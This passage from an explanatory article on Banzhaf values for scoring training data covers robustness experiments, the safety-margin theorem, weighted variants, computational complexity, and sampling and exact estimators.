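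Wang and Jia tested how much this matters on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, after randomly changing 10 per cent of the labels. They sampled training sets and trained five small neural networks on each, using different random seeds, to get five versions of every score. They picked 20 images, five of them mislabelled, to show how the scores varied. The table gives the average rank correlation between versions, which is 1 if the order is always the same and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

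| Score | How Wang and Jia estimated it | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Exact formula, with repeated training | 0.001 |
| Shapley | Adding images one at a time in random orders | 0.038 |
| Banzhaf | Random training sets, each image present with probability 1/2 | 0.856 |

The leave-one-out and Shapley rankings were close to random. For either score and any cut-off up to 50 per cent, fewer than a tenth of the top-ranked points stayed at the top in all five versions.

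The middle column matters because each version used the same budget of 50,000 training sets. One random order of 2,000 images takes about 2,000 trainings, so the budget covers about 25 orders, and each Shapley score averages only about 25 differences. The leave-one-out scores need 2,001 training sets, so the budget allows about 25 repeats of each. But the Banzhaf estimate for an image is the average accuracy of the models trained with it minus the average accuracy of those trained without it, so all 50,000 models count towards every image's score.

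If random training shifts each accuracy independently by a typical amount σ, the resulting noise is about 0.28σ in a Shapley score and 0.009σ in a Banzhaf score, about thirty times less. The experiment therefore compares estimators as well as values. Wang and Jia acknowledge this in an appendix and say they used the best-known estimator for each value.

The five versions also used the same sampled training sets and differed only in their random seeds. An image can get a high score because it happened to be in good training sets, and because this luck was the same in all five versions, it raises the measured agreement. The figure of 0.856 therefore shows that the Banzhaf ranking stays similar when the models are retrained on the same sets, but not how similar it would stay with newly sampled sets.

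Wang and Jia also ran a test without estimators, using ten synthetic data points, few enough to train a model on every subset. They added random noise to each model's accuracy. According to Li and Yu (2023), in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, the Banzhaf ranking was also the most stable in this test, so the estimator probably doesn't fully explain its stability.

### The safety margin

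Wang and Jia's theorem explains why the weights themselves matter. It concerns pairs of points that the true utility function separates clearly. Points i and j are τ-distinguishable if, at every size from 0 to n − 2, the average of U(S+i) − U(S+j) over all sets S of that size without i or j is at least τ, where S+i is the training set S with point i added. For example, suppose photograph c has the wrong label. With no other photograph, a gives an accuracy of 0.70 and c gives 0.46, a gap of 0.24. With b added to each, the accuracies are 0.72 and 0.66, a gap of 0.06. The pair a and c is therefore 0.06-distinguishable.

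The total noise is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in U(S) over all 2^n subsets S. The safety margin of a semivalue is the smallest total noise that can tie the scores of some τ-distinguishable pair or reverse their order.

Let p_s be the weight that a semivalue gives to each marginal contribution to a set of size s. Point i can join a set S that contains neither point, or join S+j, and the same goes for j. Subtracting j's score from i's leaves

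score of i − score of j = the sum of q_s × [U(S+i) − U(S+j)] over all sets S without i or j

where q_s = p_s + p_(s+1). The weights q_s add up to 1 over the 2^(n−2) possible sets S. The scores of a τ-distinguishable pair therefore differ by at least τ, and by exactly τ if the average gap is τ at every size.

Noise has to cancel this difference to change the order. It does so most cheaply by changing each accuracy in proportion to its weight, lowering U(S+i) and raising U(S+j). The total noise needed is then

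safety margin = τ / √(2 × the sum of q_s² over all sets S without i or j)

The safety margin is largest when the sum of squares is smallest. Numbers that add up to 1 have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, and the Banzhaf value makes every q_s equal to 1/2^(n−2). No semivalue therefore has a larger safety margin than the Banzhaf value, which proves the theorem. Noise does the most damage where the weight is concentrated, and the Banzhaf value spreads the weight evenly.

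For example, the Banzhaf values of photographs a and c differ by 0.15. The smallest change that makes them equal lowers the accuracies for a alone and for a with b by 0.075 each, and raises those for c alone and for c with b by the same amount, for a total noise of 0.15. The leave-one-out scores differ by 0.06 and depend on fewer accuracies. Lowering the accuracy for a with b by 0.03 and raising the one for c with b by 0.03 makes them equal, for a total noise of 0.042.

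Wang and Jia give the following margins.

| Score | Safety margin | With 10 points | With 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | τ | τ | τ |
| Shapley | less than τ(n − 1) | 5.8τ | 13.0τ |
| Banzhaf | τ × 2^(n/2−1) | 16τ | 512τ |

These figures are all too large by a factor of √2. With two data points, i and j, every semivalue compares U(i) with U(j). If these differ by τ, moving each by τ/2 toward the other produces a tie, so the total noise is τ/√2 instead of τ. For each S, the noise can change both accuracies, U(S+i) and U(S+j), but Wang and Jia's proof counts only one of them. The correct Banzhaf margin is τ × 2^((n−3)/2). The error is the same for every semivalue, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

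The Banzhaf value shares the largest margin with other semivalues. Wang and Jia point out that any weights for which p_s + p_(s+1) is constant achieve it, so subsets of even and odd size could have different weights, though they see no natural reason for this. For three points, the Shapley value has weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so both sums are 1/2, and it separates a from c by 0.15, as the Banzhaf value does. With four or more points, the Shapley value no longer has the largest margin. If the weights must also stay consistent when points join or leave, the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue with the largest margin for every number of points.

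### How much noise does the margin allow?

The Banzhaf margin grows exponentially with n, but so does the total noise, because it covers 2^n subsets. If every accuracy is wrong by ε, the total noise is ε × 2^(n/2). Dividing the correct Banzhaf margin by 2^(n/2) leaves about 0.35τ, so the theorem guarantees the order of two points only if the typical error in an accuracy is less than about a third of the gap between them.

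This condition is demanding because τ is the smallest gap across all sizes. One image among thousands may change the accuracy by far less than repeating the training run would. Kwon and Zou's results suggest that the gap between a good point and a bad one is often close to zero in large training sets. Such a pair is distinguishable only for a tiny τ, or for none, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about it.

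The guarantee also covers the worst possible noise, which shifts every accuracy in the most harmful direction for the given weights, although random training does not produce such noise. Wang and Jia list this as a limitation but defend the choice. They could not find a usable formula for the noise even when fitting a straight line through the origin by gradient descent from a random starting point. Noise can also come from hardware faults, software bugs or deliberate attacks, and nobody can measure it separately for every subset.

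Equal weights are best against ordinary random noise as well as in the worst case. Suppose the noise is independent for each subset, with the same standard deviation σ. The noise in the difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of σ × √(2 × the sum of q_s²). If the gap is τ at every size, the true difference between the scores is τ. Dividing τ by that standard deviation gives exactly the safety margin divided by σ, so the equal weights that maximize the safety margin also maximize this ratio.

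The more important assumptions are that the noise is equally large for every subset and that the gap is the same at every size. The second fails for photographs a and c, whose gap is 0.24 without b and 0.06 with it. With equal weights, the order can change once the total noise reaches 0.15. With weights of 0.8 on the larger gap and 0.2 on the smaller one, that threshold rises to about 0.175. These weights result from including each of the other photographs with probability 0.2 instead of 1/2.

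### Changing the joining probability

Li and Yu study the whole family of weighted Banzhaf values, in which each of the other points joins the training set with a fixed probability t that need not be 1/2. With t = 0, the score compares a model trained on the point alone with an untrained one.

They ask which t is best for a particular pattern of noise, which they call Kronecker noise. Each data point has two random numbers, one that applies when the point is in the training set and one that applies when it is out. The noise in U(S) is the product of the n numbers that apply. Let v_in and v_out be the variances of the two numbers and c their covariance. If c is smaller than both variances, the most robust semivalue is the weighted Banzhaf value with

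t = (v_out − c) / (v_out + v_in − 2c)

When the two variances are equal, t is 1/2. Suppose instead that c = 0, v_out = 1.5 and v_in = 0.5. Each point added to the training set then divides the noise variance by three, so the accuracies of large training sets are much more reliable than those of small ones. The formula gives t = 0.75, which makes the weight of each training set inversely proportional to its noise variance.

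Li and Yu define robustness differently from Wang and Jia. They look for the semivalue whose scores vary least from run to run, regardless of how far apart the true scores are. A semivalue could do well on this criterion by giving every point nearly the same score.

They then measured stability on real data, usually with 1,000 training points, 20 per cent of them mislabelled. They ranked the points with ten random seeds and averaged the rank correlation over all 45 pairs of rankings. The table shows five of the 20 datasets they report.

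| Dataset | Most stable t | Rank correlation at that t | Banzhaf (t = 1/2) | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 0.50 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.197 |
| covertype | 0.35 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.234 |
| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.680 | 0.581 | 0.011 |
| gas | 0.05 | 0.959 | 0.729 | 0.063 |
| phoneme | 0.85 | 0.783 | 0.588 | 0.325 |

The ordinary Banzhaf value (t = 1/2) was the most stable member of its family on only one of the 20 datasets. The best t was below 1/2 on 16 and above it on three. But the average improvement over t = 1/2 was only about 0.09, and Li and Yu picked the best of 21 settings after seeing the results. The ordinary Banzhaf value was still more stable than the Shapley value on all 20 datasets and than four versions of Beta Shapley on 19. As in Wang and Jia's experiment, the values used different estimators, which helps the Banzhaf family.

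A likely reason for the low values of t is that nobody can use all 2^n subsets. Equal weights have their exponential advantage only in an exact calculation, which needs all of them. With a fixed number of trained models, the noise in a weighted Banzhaf score is proportional to 1/√(t(1 − t)), which is smallest at t = 1/2 and 25 per cent larger at t = 0.2. The training sets are smaller at t = 0.2, and if the difference between two points' scores is more than 25 per cent larger there, t = 0.2 separates them better. This is true of photographs a and c, whose scores differ by 0.204 at t = 0.2 and by 0.15 at t = 1/2.

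There is no reliable way to choose t in advance. Li and Yu fitted their noise model to two real datasets, but with only ten training points each, because the noise pattern has an entry for every pair of subsets. Their formula gave t = 0.53 for both, and this was the most stable setting in each case. But for one of the datasets, phoneme, the most stable t with 1,000 points was 0.85. Li and Yu acknowledge that their noise model is idealised.

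A stable ranking also isn't necessarily a good one. Ranking the points by file name would be perfectly stable but wouldn't measure their contribution. On one dataset, t = 0 gave a rank correlation of 0.997, although it compares models trained on a single example with untrained ones. Li and Yu found that the most stable value was not the best at detecting wrong labels.

### Half of the data

Most subsets of a large training set contain about half the points, so these subsets dominate the Banzhaf value. When one of 10,000 points is scored, each of the other 9,999 is included with probability one half, so the subsets average about 5,000 points, with a standard deviation of 50. More than 95 per cent of the weight falls on subsets of 4,900 to 5,100 points, while Data Shapley gives these sizes about 2 per cent of its weight.

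In a data set of 10,000 points, a Banzhaf score measures how much a point helps a model trained on about half of the data. The score averages over 2^9,999 subsets, but subsets of 500 or 9,500 points have almost no effect on it. A weighted Banzhaf value, which includes each of the other points with probability t, also concentrates on a narrow range of sizes. With t = 0.2, nearly all the weight falls on training sets of about 2,000 points.

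One advantage of the Banzhaf value is that very small training sets hardly affect it. Diehl and Wilson point out that U is often poorly defined for such sets. For example, ordinary linear regression with 100 variables has no unique solution for fewer than 100 records, so an analyst has to choose how to define U, and several choices are reasonable. One software package ignores training sets of fewer than five points by default. With 1,000 records, sets of fewer than 100 have practically no weight in the Banzhaf value but a tenth of the weight in Data Shapley, so these choices can change the Data Shapley scores.

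This may also make the Banzhaf ranking less sensitive to how the user measures performance. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) scored eight datasets twice, once with accuracy as the utility and once with the F1 score, which measures how well a model finds the members of one class without false alarms. It compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The Banzhaf rankings agreed more closely than the Shapley rankings on seven of the datasets. The exception was Pol, where the correlation was 0.40 for Banzhaf and 0.67 for Shapley. On a dataset of credit records, it was 0.87 for Banzhaf and −0.47 for Shapley, so switching from accuracy to F1 reversed much of the Shapley order. Small training sets are a plausible cause, because a model trained on a few examples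 may put everything in one class, which can give it a fair accuracy but an F1 score of 0.

The main drawback is that a single point has little effect on a model trained on thousands of others. If the effect shrinks in proportion to 1/s², it is 10,000 times smaller with 5,000 other points than with 50. The average effect is therefore very small and hard to measure, and estimating it takes many models.

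The Banzhaf value also gives redundant data points almost no credit. Suppose that adding any one of ten near-identical photographs raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, and adding the other nine changes nothing. A photograph improves accuracy only when the other nine are all absent, which is true of one of the 512 possible subsets of those nine. Its Banzhaf value is therefore about 0.02 points, while its Shapley value is 1 point. The ten Banzhaf values add up to about 0.2 points, so a user who deleted the lowest-scoring data might delete all ten and lose 10 points of accuracy. The leave-one-out score is even worse, because it is 0 for each photograph.

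Half of the data is also an arbitrary size for the user. Someone who wants to keep the best 500 of 10,000 points might prefer to know how much each one helps a small training set. Tian and colleagues found that scores that give more weight to small training sets could have an advantage when selecting very little data. Scores that give more weight to large training sets did not work well when selecting most of the data, because they don't account for how points perform in small sets. Tian and colleagues combined the scores with their own selection method, so a simple ranking might behave differently. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) stresses that any data value depends on both a utility function and a choice of weights. For the Banzhaf value, choosing the weights amounts to picking one training-set size, and the safety margin favours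 half of the data because most subsets are about that size.

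## How can Banzhaf values be computed or estimated?

The Banzhaf formula averages over every coalition, and each new player doubles the number of coalitions. A computer can still go through all 134 million coalitions of the EU's 27 members by counting from 0 to 2^27 − 1 and reading each number in binary. As Napel explains, 21 is 10101 in binary, which stands for the coalition of members 1, 3 and 5. But the IMF's 191 members can form about 3 × 10^57 coalitions, far too many for any computer to go through. Valuing training data is harder still, because finding a single coalition's payoff can mean training a model. If that takes ten seconds, going through all the subsets of just 30 photographs takes about 340 years.

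Banzhaf values can be computed exactly, without checking every coalition, for voting rules with modest weights and for some simple classifiers. For most other payoffs, researchers estimate the values from a sample of coalitions.

### Why exact counting is hard

A voter with one vote has a swing only when the others voting yes have exactly one vote less than the quota. Finding this voter's Banzhaf measure therefore means counting the subsets of the other voters' weights that add up to that total. Luxembourg was powerless in 1958 because no such subset existed.

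Counting a voter's swings can also tell us how many ways there are to make a logical formula true. Kaczmarek and Rothe use a method that turns the formula into a list of weights and a target total. Each subset of the weights that adds up to the target corresponds to exactly one way of making the formula true. If we treat the weights as voters' votes, set the quota one above the target, and add a voter with one vote, the new voter has one swing for each way of making the formula true. A fast method for computing Banzhaf measures in every weighted voting game would therefore also give a fast way to count the solutions of any such formula.

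Prasad and Kelly proved in 1990 that computing the Banzhaf measure is #P-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class #P ("sharp P"). This class contains the problems of counting solutions to problems in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as whether a formula can be made true. Counting the solutions is at least as hard as answering the yes-or-no question, since the count also gives that answer. Nobody knows a fast method for computing the Banzhaf measure, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

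Approximating a Banzhaf value to within a factor of two is still hard. The approximation must be 0 for a null player and positive for any other player, so it would reveal whether any subset hits the target, which is an NP-hard question. Estimating the value to within one percentage point is much easier because it doesn't require distinguishing a tiny value from zero.

Questions about changing the membership are even harder. Kaczmarek and Rothe study whether removing at most k players from a weighted voting game can lower a given player's Banzhaf measure. The obvious approach is to try many possible sets of players to remove, with a new count for each. They prove that the problem is complete for a class that contains both NP and the problems that can be solved with a single count.

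### Counting totals instead of coalitions

The hard cases need enormous weights, with a number of digits that grows with the length of the formula. When the weights are modest, many coalitions have the same total, so we can count them together. For example, a hundred voters with 1,000 votes between them can form about 10^30 coalitions, but these have at most 1,001 different totals.

The generating function does this counting by multiplying polynomials. Each voter with weight w contributes a factor 1 + x^w, where the 1 stands for staying out of the coalition and x^w for joining it. Multiplying powers of x adds their exponents, so the coefficient of x^t in the product is the number of coalitions with total weight t.

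Take voter C in the council of five, [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15]. The other four voters have 35, 20, 15 and 15 votes, and their product is

(1 + x^35)(1 + x^20)(1 + x^15)² = 1 + 2x^15 + x^20 + x^30 + 3x^35 + 3x^50 + x^55 + x^65 + 2x^70 + x^85

The coefficients add up to 16, one for each coalition. C has a swing when the others have between 36 and 50 votes, and the only term in that range is 3x^50. This gives C's three swings without listing any coalitions.

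A computer does the same arithmetic by dynamic programming, using a table of how many coalitions have each total weight. The table starts with only the empty coalition, which has weight 0. To add a voter with weight w, the computer adds the old count for total t − w to the count for each total t. It can ignore totals at or above the quota q, so n voters need about n × q additions.

Subtraction can remove a voter from the whole council's table, so the table does not have to be rebuilt for each voter. The full table has 1 coalition with 20 votes, 4 with 35 and 6 with 50. C has 15 votes, and the 20-vote coalition does not include C, so adding C to it gives one of the 35-vote coalitions. The other 4 − 1 = 3 do not include C. Adding C to each of those gives 3 of the 50-vote coalitions, which leaves 6 − 3 = 3 without C. Doing this for every voter gives all their measures in about n × q steps overall.

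*Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* reduces this to the order of n + q log q steps. The algorithm has three stages:

1. It finds the table for all the voters with the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for multiplying long polynomials quickly.
2. It replaces each entry with a running total, the number of coalitions with at most that many votes.
3. It finds the swings for each different weight by adding and subtracting running totals.

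In the council of five, 19 coalitions have at most 50 votes, 12 have at most 35, 5 have at most 20 and 1 has at most 5. Of the coalitions without C, 19 − 12 + 5 − 1 = 11 have at most 50 votes and 12 − 5 + 1 = 8 have at most 35. The difference, 3, is the number of swings C has. The limit falls by C's weight, 15, at each step, so a voter with weight w needs about q/w terms. Voters with equal weights share one calculation, so the total for all voters is q/1 + q/2 + q/3 and so on, or about q log q terms.

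With 200 voters and a quota of a million, n × q is 200 million and q log₂ q is about 20 million. The actual speedup is probably less than tenfold, since a step of the Fourier transform takes longer than an addition. The analysis also assumes that adding two n-digit binary numbers takes one step, although ordinary processors handle 64 digits at a time. With 20 voters and the same quota, the new method has no clear advantage over the table.

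The same approach takes longer for the Shapley–Shubik index, about n × q log q steps. The index's weights depend on how many voters are in a coalition, so the table has to record sizes as well as votes.

These methods suit rules with one set of weights. For the Council of the EU, a table would need entries for each combination of number of states and population. With population counted to the person, it would have more entries than there are coalitions, so going through the coalitions directly is simpler.

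### Sampling coalitions

The mathematicians Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley estimated power from a random sample before they used generating functions for the US Electoral College in 1962. A Banzhaf measure can be estimated by sampling coalitions at random, as an opinion poll samples people. If a voter has a swing in 3,000 of 10,000 randomly drawn coalitions, the measure is about 0.30, and the error is probably less than 0.01. The sample size needed for this accuracy doesn't depend on the number of possible coalitions.

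Sampling also works for payoffs with no weights or quota, but each draw can take a lot of computation. The simple method handles each player separately. To estimate photograph a's Banzhaf value, it repeatedly draws a random set of the other photographs, trains one model on that set and another on the set plus a, and averages the differences in accuracy. Each pair of models contributes to only one photograph's estimate, so with 50,000 models and 2,000 photographs, each photograph gets only 12 or 13 pairs.

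Wang and Jia use every model for every score. They draw training sets in which each point is present with probability 1/2, train a model on each, and estimate a point's value as

average U of the sampled sets with the point − average U of the sampled sets without it

They call this maximum sample reuse. If we use all eight subsets of the three photographs, it gives the exact Banzhaf values, 0.695 − 0.58 = 0.115 for a and 0.62 − 0.655 = −0.035 for c.

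With fewer sets, the estimate can be very inaccurate. Suppose we have every set except the empty one and the full one. The sets with c have accuracies of 0.46, 0.66 and 0.66, and those without it have 0.70, 0.70 and 0.72, so the estimate for c is −0.113, about three times the size of the true value. The sets without c contain four copies of the useful photographs a and b, while the sets with c contain only two, so the estimate attributes to c some of the accuracy lost because a and b are missing. The simple method avoids this because the two models it compares differ only in c.

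### How many models does sampling need?

Wang and Jia prove how many models are enough to keep the error in every player's score below ε with high probability. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the simple method needs about n/ε² models for n players, while sample reuse needs about 1/ε². With 2,000 images as the players, sample reuse needs about 1/2,000 as many models.

Wang and Jia also prove that no method can estimate Banzhaf values to within ε with fewer than about 1/ε evaluations of the payoff. Suppose a player changes the payoff from 0 to 1 in a fraction 2ε of the coalitions and has no effect in the rest. To distinguish this player from a null player, a method has to find at least one of those coalitions, which takes about 1/(2ε) attempts if they are scattered at random. Wang and Jia describe their estimator as close to optimal, with "an extra factor of" 1/ε, which is 1,000 when ε is 0.001.

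The lower bound is probably too low, though. A player whose contributions are +1 and −1 almost equally often is harder to assess, because detecting a slight excess of positive contributions is like detecting a slight bias in a coin, which takes about 1/ε² tosses. Sample reuse therefore seems to achieve the best possible rate for arbitrary payoffs.

The number of players n affects the 1/ε² formula mainly through ε, which has to shrink as n grows because the scores shrink. Let σ be the standard deviation of U across random training sets. A player's score is twice its first-order Fourier coefficient, and the squares of all the coefficients except the constant add up to at most σ². The squared scores therefore add up to at most 4σ², so a typical score is no larger than 2σ/√n. With m trained models, the typical error of a sample-reuse estimate is about 2σ/√m, so a typical score is hard to distinguish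 from the error unless m is well above n.

Suppose there are 10,000 training points and accuracy varies by one percentage point between random halves of the data. A typical point's Banzhaf value is then at most 0.02 percentage points, and reducing the estimation error to a tenth of that requires training a million models. Wang and Jia's experiment with 2,000 images used 25 models per image, or 50,000 in total, so typical values could be at most five times the error. At ten seconds per model, training those 50,000 models would take nearly six days on one machine.

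The proven guarantee is much weaker than this estimate because it has to hold for any payoffs between 0 and 1, whereas models trained on random halves of a data set usually have similar accuracies. For 2,000 images, 50,000 models and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula in Wang and Jia's proof gives an ε of about 0.09, or nine percentage points of accuracy.

### Is sample reuse special to the Banzhaf value?

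Wang and Jia claimed in 2022 that the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue used to score data that has an efficient estimator of this kind. One of their two reasons is that if we sample all subsets equally and then correct the weights to get the Shapley value, some corrections are very large. With 24 points, a point's contribution to the empty set has a weight of 1/24 in the Shapley value and 1/2^23 in the Banzhaf value, so the correction multiplies it by about 350,000. A sample that includes the empty set gives an estimate that is far off, and one that misses it leaves out a large part of the score.

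Wang and Jia's second reason is a proof that no other way of drawing the sets makes the difference of two averages equal the Shapley value. But the proof allows an exception for weights that form a geometric series, in which each extra member of a coalition multiplies the weight by the same number. These are the weighted Banzhaf values, in which each other player joins with a fixed probability t, and the multiplier is t/(1 − t). Drawing sets with t = 0.2 and subtracting the two averages therefore gives the weighted Banzhaf value for t = 0.2. The claim was already too strong by their own proof, although they noted that the Banzhaf value was the only data-scoring method known to fit.

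A plain difference of averages is also not the only way to reuse every model. Li and Yu (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, sort the sampled sets by size. For each size s, they take the average payoff of the sets of s players that include player i, and subtract the average payoff of the sets of s − 1 players that don't. Each semivalue is a weighted average of these differences. For photograph a, they are:

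| Size of set with a | Average U with a | Average U without a, one size smaller | Difference | Banzhaf weight | Shapley weight | Leave-one-out weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |

The weights give 0.115 for the Banzhaf value, 0.1167 for the Shapley value and 0.04 for the leave-one-out score, as before. Every trained model contributes to every player's differences, and no correction is larger than 1. Li and Yu compute the terms for the smallest and largest coalition sizes exactly, which takes 2n + 2 models, and sample the sizes in between.

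They measure error as the square root of the sum of squared errors across all scores. To reach a fixed error, their estimator needs about n log n models for the Shapley value and the usual versions of Beta Shapley, and the same sample serves for all of them. The best earlier guarantee for the Shapley value was about n(log n)². Wang and Jia proved the same n log n rate for the Banzhaf value, so by this measure it no longer has a proven advantage.

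The shared sample does worse for the Banzhaf value itself, needing about n^1.5 × log n models. Nearly all the Banzhaf weight falls on sets whose size is within a few multiples of √n of n/2, and only about 1/√n of the shared sample falls in that range. Li and Yu also describe a version that chooses the set sizes for one value at a time, which brings the number of models needed back to n log n for the weighted Banzhaf values. The shared sample is useful when someone doesn't yet know which semivalue will work best and wants to try several without training new models.

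So other semivalues can reuse every sampled model too, but only the Banzhaf family can use the simplest estimator, which treats all the sampled models alike without sorting them by size.

### Fitting a line instead of averaging

A player's Banzhaf value equals the player's coefficient in the best linear fit to the payoffs of all coalitions. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) estimates that fit from a sample. The method draws random coalitions, pairs each with its complement (the coalition of everyone left out), and finds the payoffs of both. It then codes each player as +1/2 if present and −1/2 if absent, and finds the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors.

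The six photograph sets used above form three complementary pairs: a with bc, b with ac, and c with ab. Subtracting the accuracies within each pair gives three equations for the scores φ:

φ_a − φ_b − φ_c = 0.70 − 0.66 = 0.04

φ_b − φ_a − φ_c = 0.70 − 0.66 = 0.04

φ_c − φ_a − φ_b = 0.46 − 0.72 = −0.26

| Photograph | Exact Banzhaf value | Sample reuse, six sets | Linear fit, same six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
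| a | 0.115 | 0.087 | 0.110 |
| b | 0.115 | 0.087 | 0.110 |
| c | −0.035 | −0.113 | −0.040 |

The fit is much more accurate because it accounts for all three photographs at once, so the effect of removing a and b is no longer attributed to c. Pairing also helps, because swapping every player's presence and absence leaves the average accuracy and all two-way interactions unchanged, so both cancel in the subtraction. The large overlap between a and b therefore causes no error here, and the only error comes from the small three-way interaction.

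Liu and colleagues tested the method on eight data sets. The players are a model's input features, such as a person's age or income, and the payoff is the model's prediction for one case when it is given only some of the features. They used models built from decision trees, whose exact Banzhaf values can be computed quickly, so they could compare the estimates with the true values. Each estimator used 20 payoffs per feature. The table gives the median error for five of the data sets, measured as the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared true values.

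| Data set | Features | Simple sampling | Sample reuse | Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.0116 | 0.0482 | 0.0006 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0019 | 0.0496 | under 0.0001 |
| Communities and Crime | 101 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 |
| TUANDROMD | 241 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

Kernel Banzhaf had the smallest error on all eight data sets, usually by a factor of ten or more. Sample reuse did worse than the simple method on all eight, although its guarantee is better by a factor of n. The error of sample reuse was close to 0.05 on the larger data sets, matching the earlier estimate. If the payoff is nearly a sum of separate contributions, the squared scores add up to about 4σ² and the squared errors to about 4σ²n/m, so the relative error is about n/m, or 1/20 here.

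The simple method works well when a player contributes nearly the same amount to every coalition, because a few differences are then enough. It is better than sample reuse when the variance of the player's contributions is below 2σ²/n. Such a low variance is plausible for the features of a fixed model, which gives the same output every time. It is much less plausible for training data, because two neural networks trained on nearly the same images differ by chance, and subtracting doesn't cancel this noise. Sample reuse is probably better for training data. Wang and Jia also found it more accurate on ten synthetic data points without training noise.

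Training noise also limits the linear fit, which can remove the other players' effects from a score but not a network's random variation. That variation averages out only over more models. The fit also needs more payoffs than players, and for 10,000 training points it becomes a large calculation. Liu and colleagues' guarantee depends on how close the payoff is to a sum of separate contributions. If the payoff is exactly such a sum, the fit is exact once the sample contains n suitably different coalitions.

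*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) extends the combination of fitting and sampling from the Banzhaf value to values that weight marginal contributions differently. Regression adjustment fits an easily analysed model to the sampled payoffs, computes that model's scores exactly, and uses sampling only for the part of the payoff that the model does not fit. For the photographs, the accuracies over all eight subsets have a standard deviation of 0.094, while the residuals from the linear fit have a standard deviation of 0.043. Sampling only the residuals would therefore roughly halve the error for the same number of trained models.

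All these methods are designed to use fewer payoffs. *DUPRE* (Pham, Sim and colleagues, 2025) instead reduces the computation needed for each payoff. It trains models on some of the coalitions and predicts the accuracy of the rest with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The predictions rely on similarity, since swapping one person for another with nearly the same data should barely change the accuracy. The uncertainty estimates also help to choose which coalition to train on next. This works with any of the sampling methods, but errors in the predictions carry over to the scores.

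### Exact values for nearest-neighbour classifiers

Exact Banzhaf values can be computed for k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, even with large data sets. These classifiers need no training. They label a new example by majority vote among the k training examples most similar to it. In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* by Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), the payoff is 1 if the classifier labels a given test example correctly and 0 if the label is wrong or the vote is tied. A training point's value for a whole test set is the average of its values for the individual test examples.

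With two possible labels, a training point with the same label as the test example can only turn a 0 into a 1, and a point with the other label can only turn a 1 into a 0. The Banzhaf value is therefore again a count of pivotal subsets divided by 2^(n−1), with a minus sign for points with the other label.

Suppose k = 1 and there are three training points. The closest and third closest have the correct label, and the second closest has the wrong one. The closest point changes a wrong answer to a right one when it joins the empty set, the second point, or the second and third together, so its value is 3/4. The second point changes a right answer to a wrong one only when it joins the third point alone, so its value is −1/4. The third point changes a wrong answer to a right one only when it joins the empty set, so its value is 1/4.

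Distant points hardly matter, because a point can have an effect only if fewer than k closer points are present. With k = 5, the 50th closest point has about a 1 in 2.4 billion chance of meeting this condition in a random half of the data.

To count the pivotal subsets for a point, Zhang and colleagues divide the other points into those closer to the test example and those farther away. One table records how many subsets of the closer points have each size and each voting margin. Other tables do the same for the nearest members of the subsets of farther points. Suppose the point has the correct label:

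- If fewer than k other points are present, it adds one vote, so it is pivotal when the vote was tied.
- If k or more are present, it pushes out the kth closest. If that one had the wrong label, the margin rises by two, so the new point is pivotal when the margin was 0 or −1. If it had the correct label, nothing changes.

Margins stay between −k and k, and at most k members of a subset vote, so the tables stay small. The calculation takes about n × k² steps in total for all the points.

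If closer neighbours get more weight in the vote, the calculation must also track which point gets pushed out. The time rises to about W × k × n², where W is the largest possible total weight of k neighbours. Zhang and colleagues prove that the general problem is #P-hard because it includes weighted voting games. As with those games, the exact method is practical only if the weights are fairly small whole numbers.

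They tested the methods with k = 5 and one test example, with a limit of ten hours per run.

| Method | Training points it could handle in ten hours |
|---|---|
| Going through every subset | Fewer than 30 |
| Exact Shapley value, same payoff | Fewer than 10,000 |
| Exact Banzhaf value, weighted votes | 10,000 |
| Exact Banzhaf value, equal votes | 1,000,000 |

The time for equal votes grows slightly faster than the number of points, because the counts become whole numbers too long for a processor to handle in one step. If U is instead the share of the k neighbours with the correct label, an older formula scales even better, giving exact Shapley values in nearly linear time. The times in the table are for a single test example, and the calculation has to be repeated for each of the others.

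Sampling takes less computation for k-nearest-neighbour models than for neural networks. In a random subset, the k + 1 points closest to the test example are enough to work out the effect of adding or removing any training point. One sample therefore gives a direct comparison for every point, which combines the advantages of the simple method and sample reuse. With 10,000 points and weighted votes, this approach was 25 times faster than the exact method if the user accepted errors of up to about 2 per cent of the largest value, but it was no faster with equal votes. Sampling random orders of the points, as is common for the Shapley value, was slower and less stable because the results need large corrections to become Banzhaf values.

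The exact method relies on payoffs of 0 and 1, so it does not extend to nearest-neighbour methods that predict a quantity such as a price. Its scores are also Banzhaf values for the nearest-neighbour classifier, so someone who trains a neural network on the same data can use them only as a substitute for the network's own Banzhaf values.

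## How well do Banzhaf data values work in practice?

Wang and Jia also tested whether their stable rankings put good training points at the top and bad ones at the bottom. They used two tasks on 13 data sets, again with neural networks.

### Two tasks on thirteen data sets

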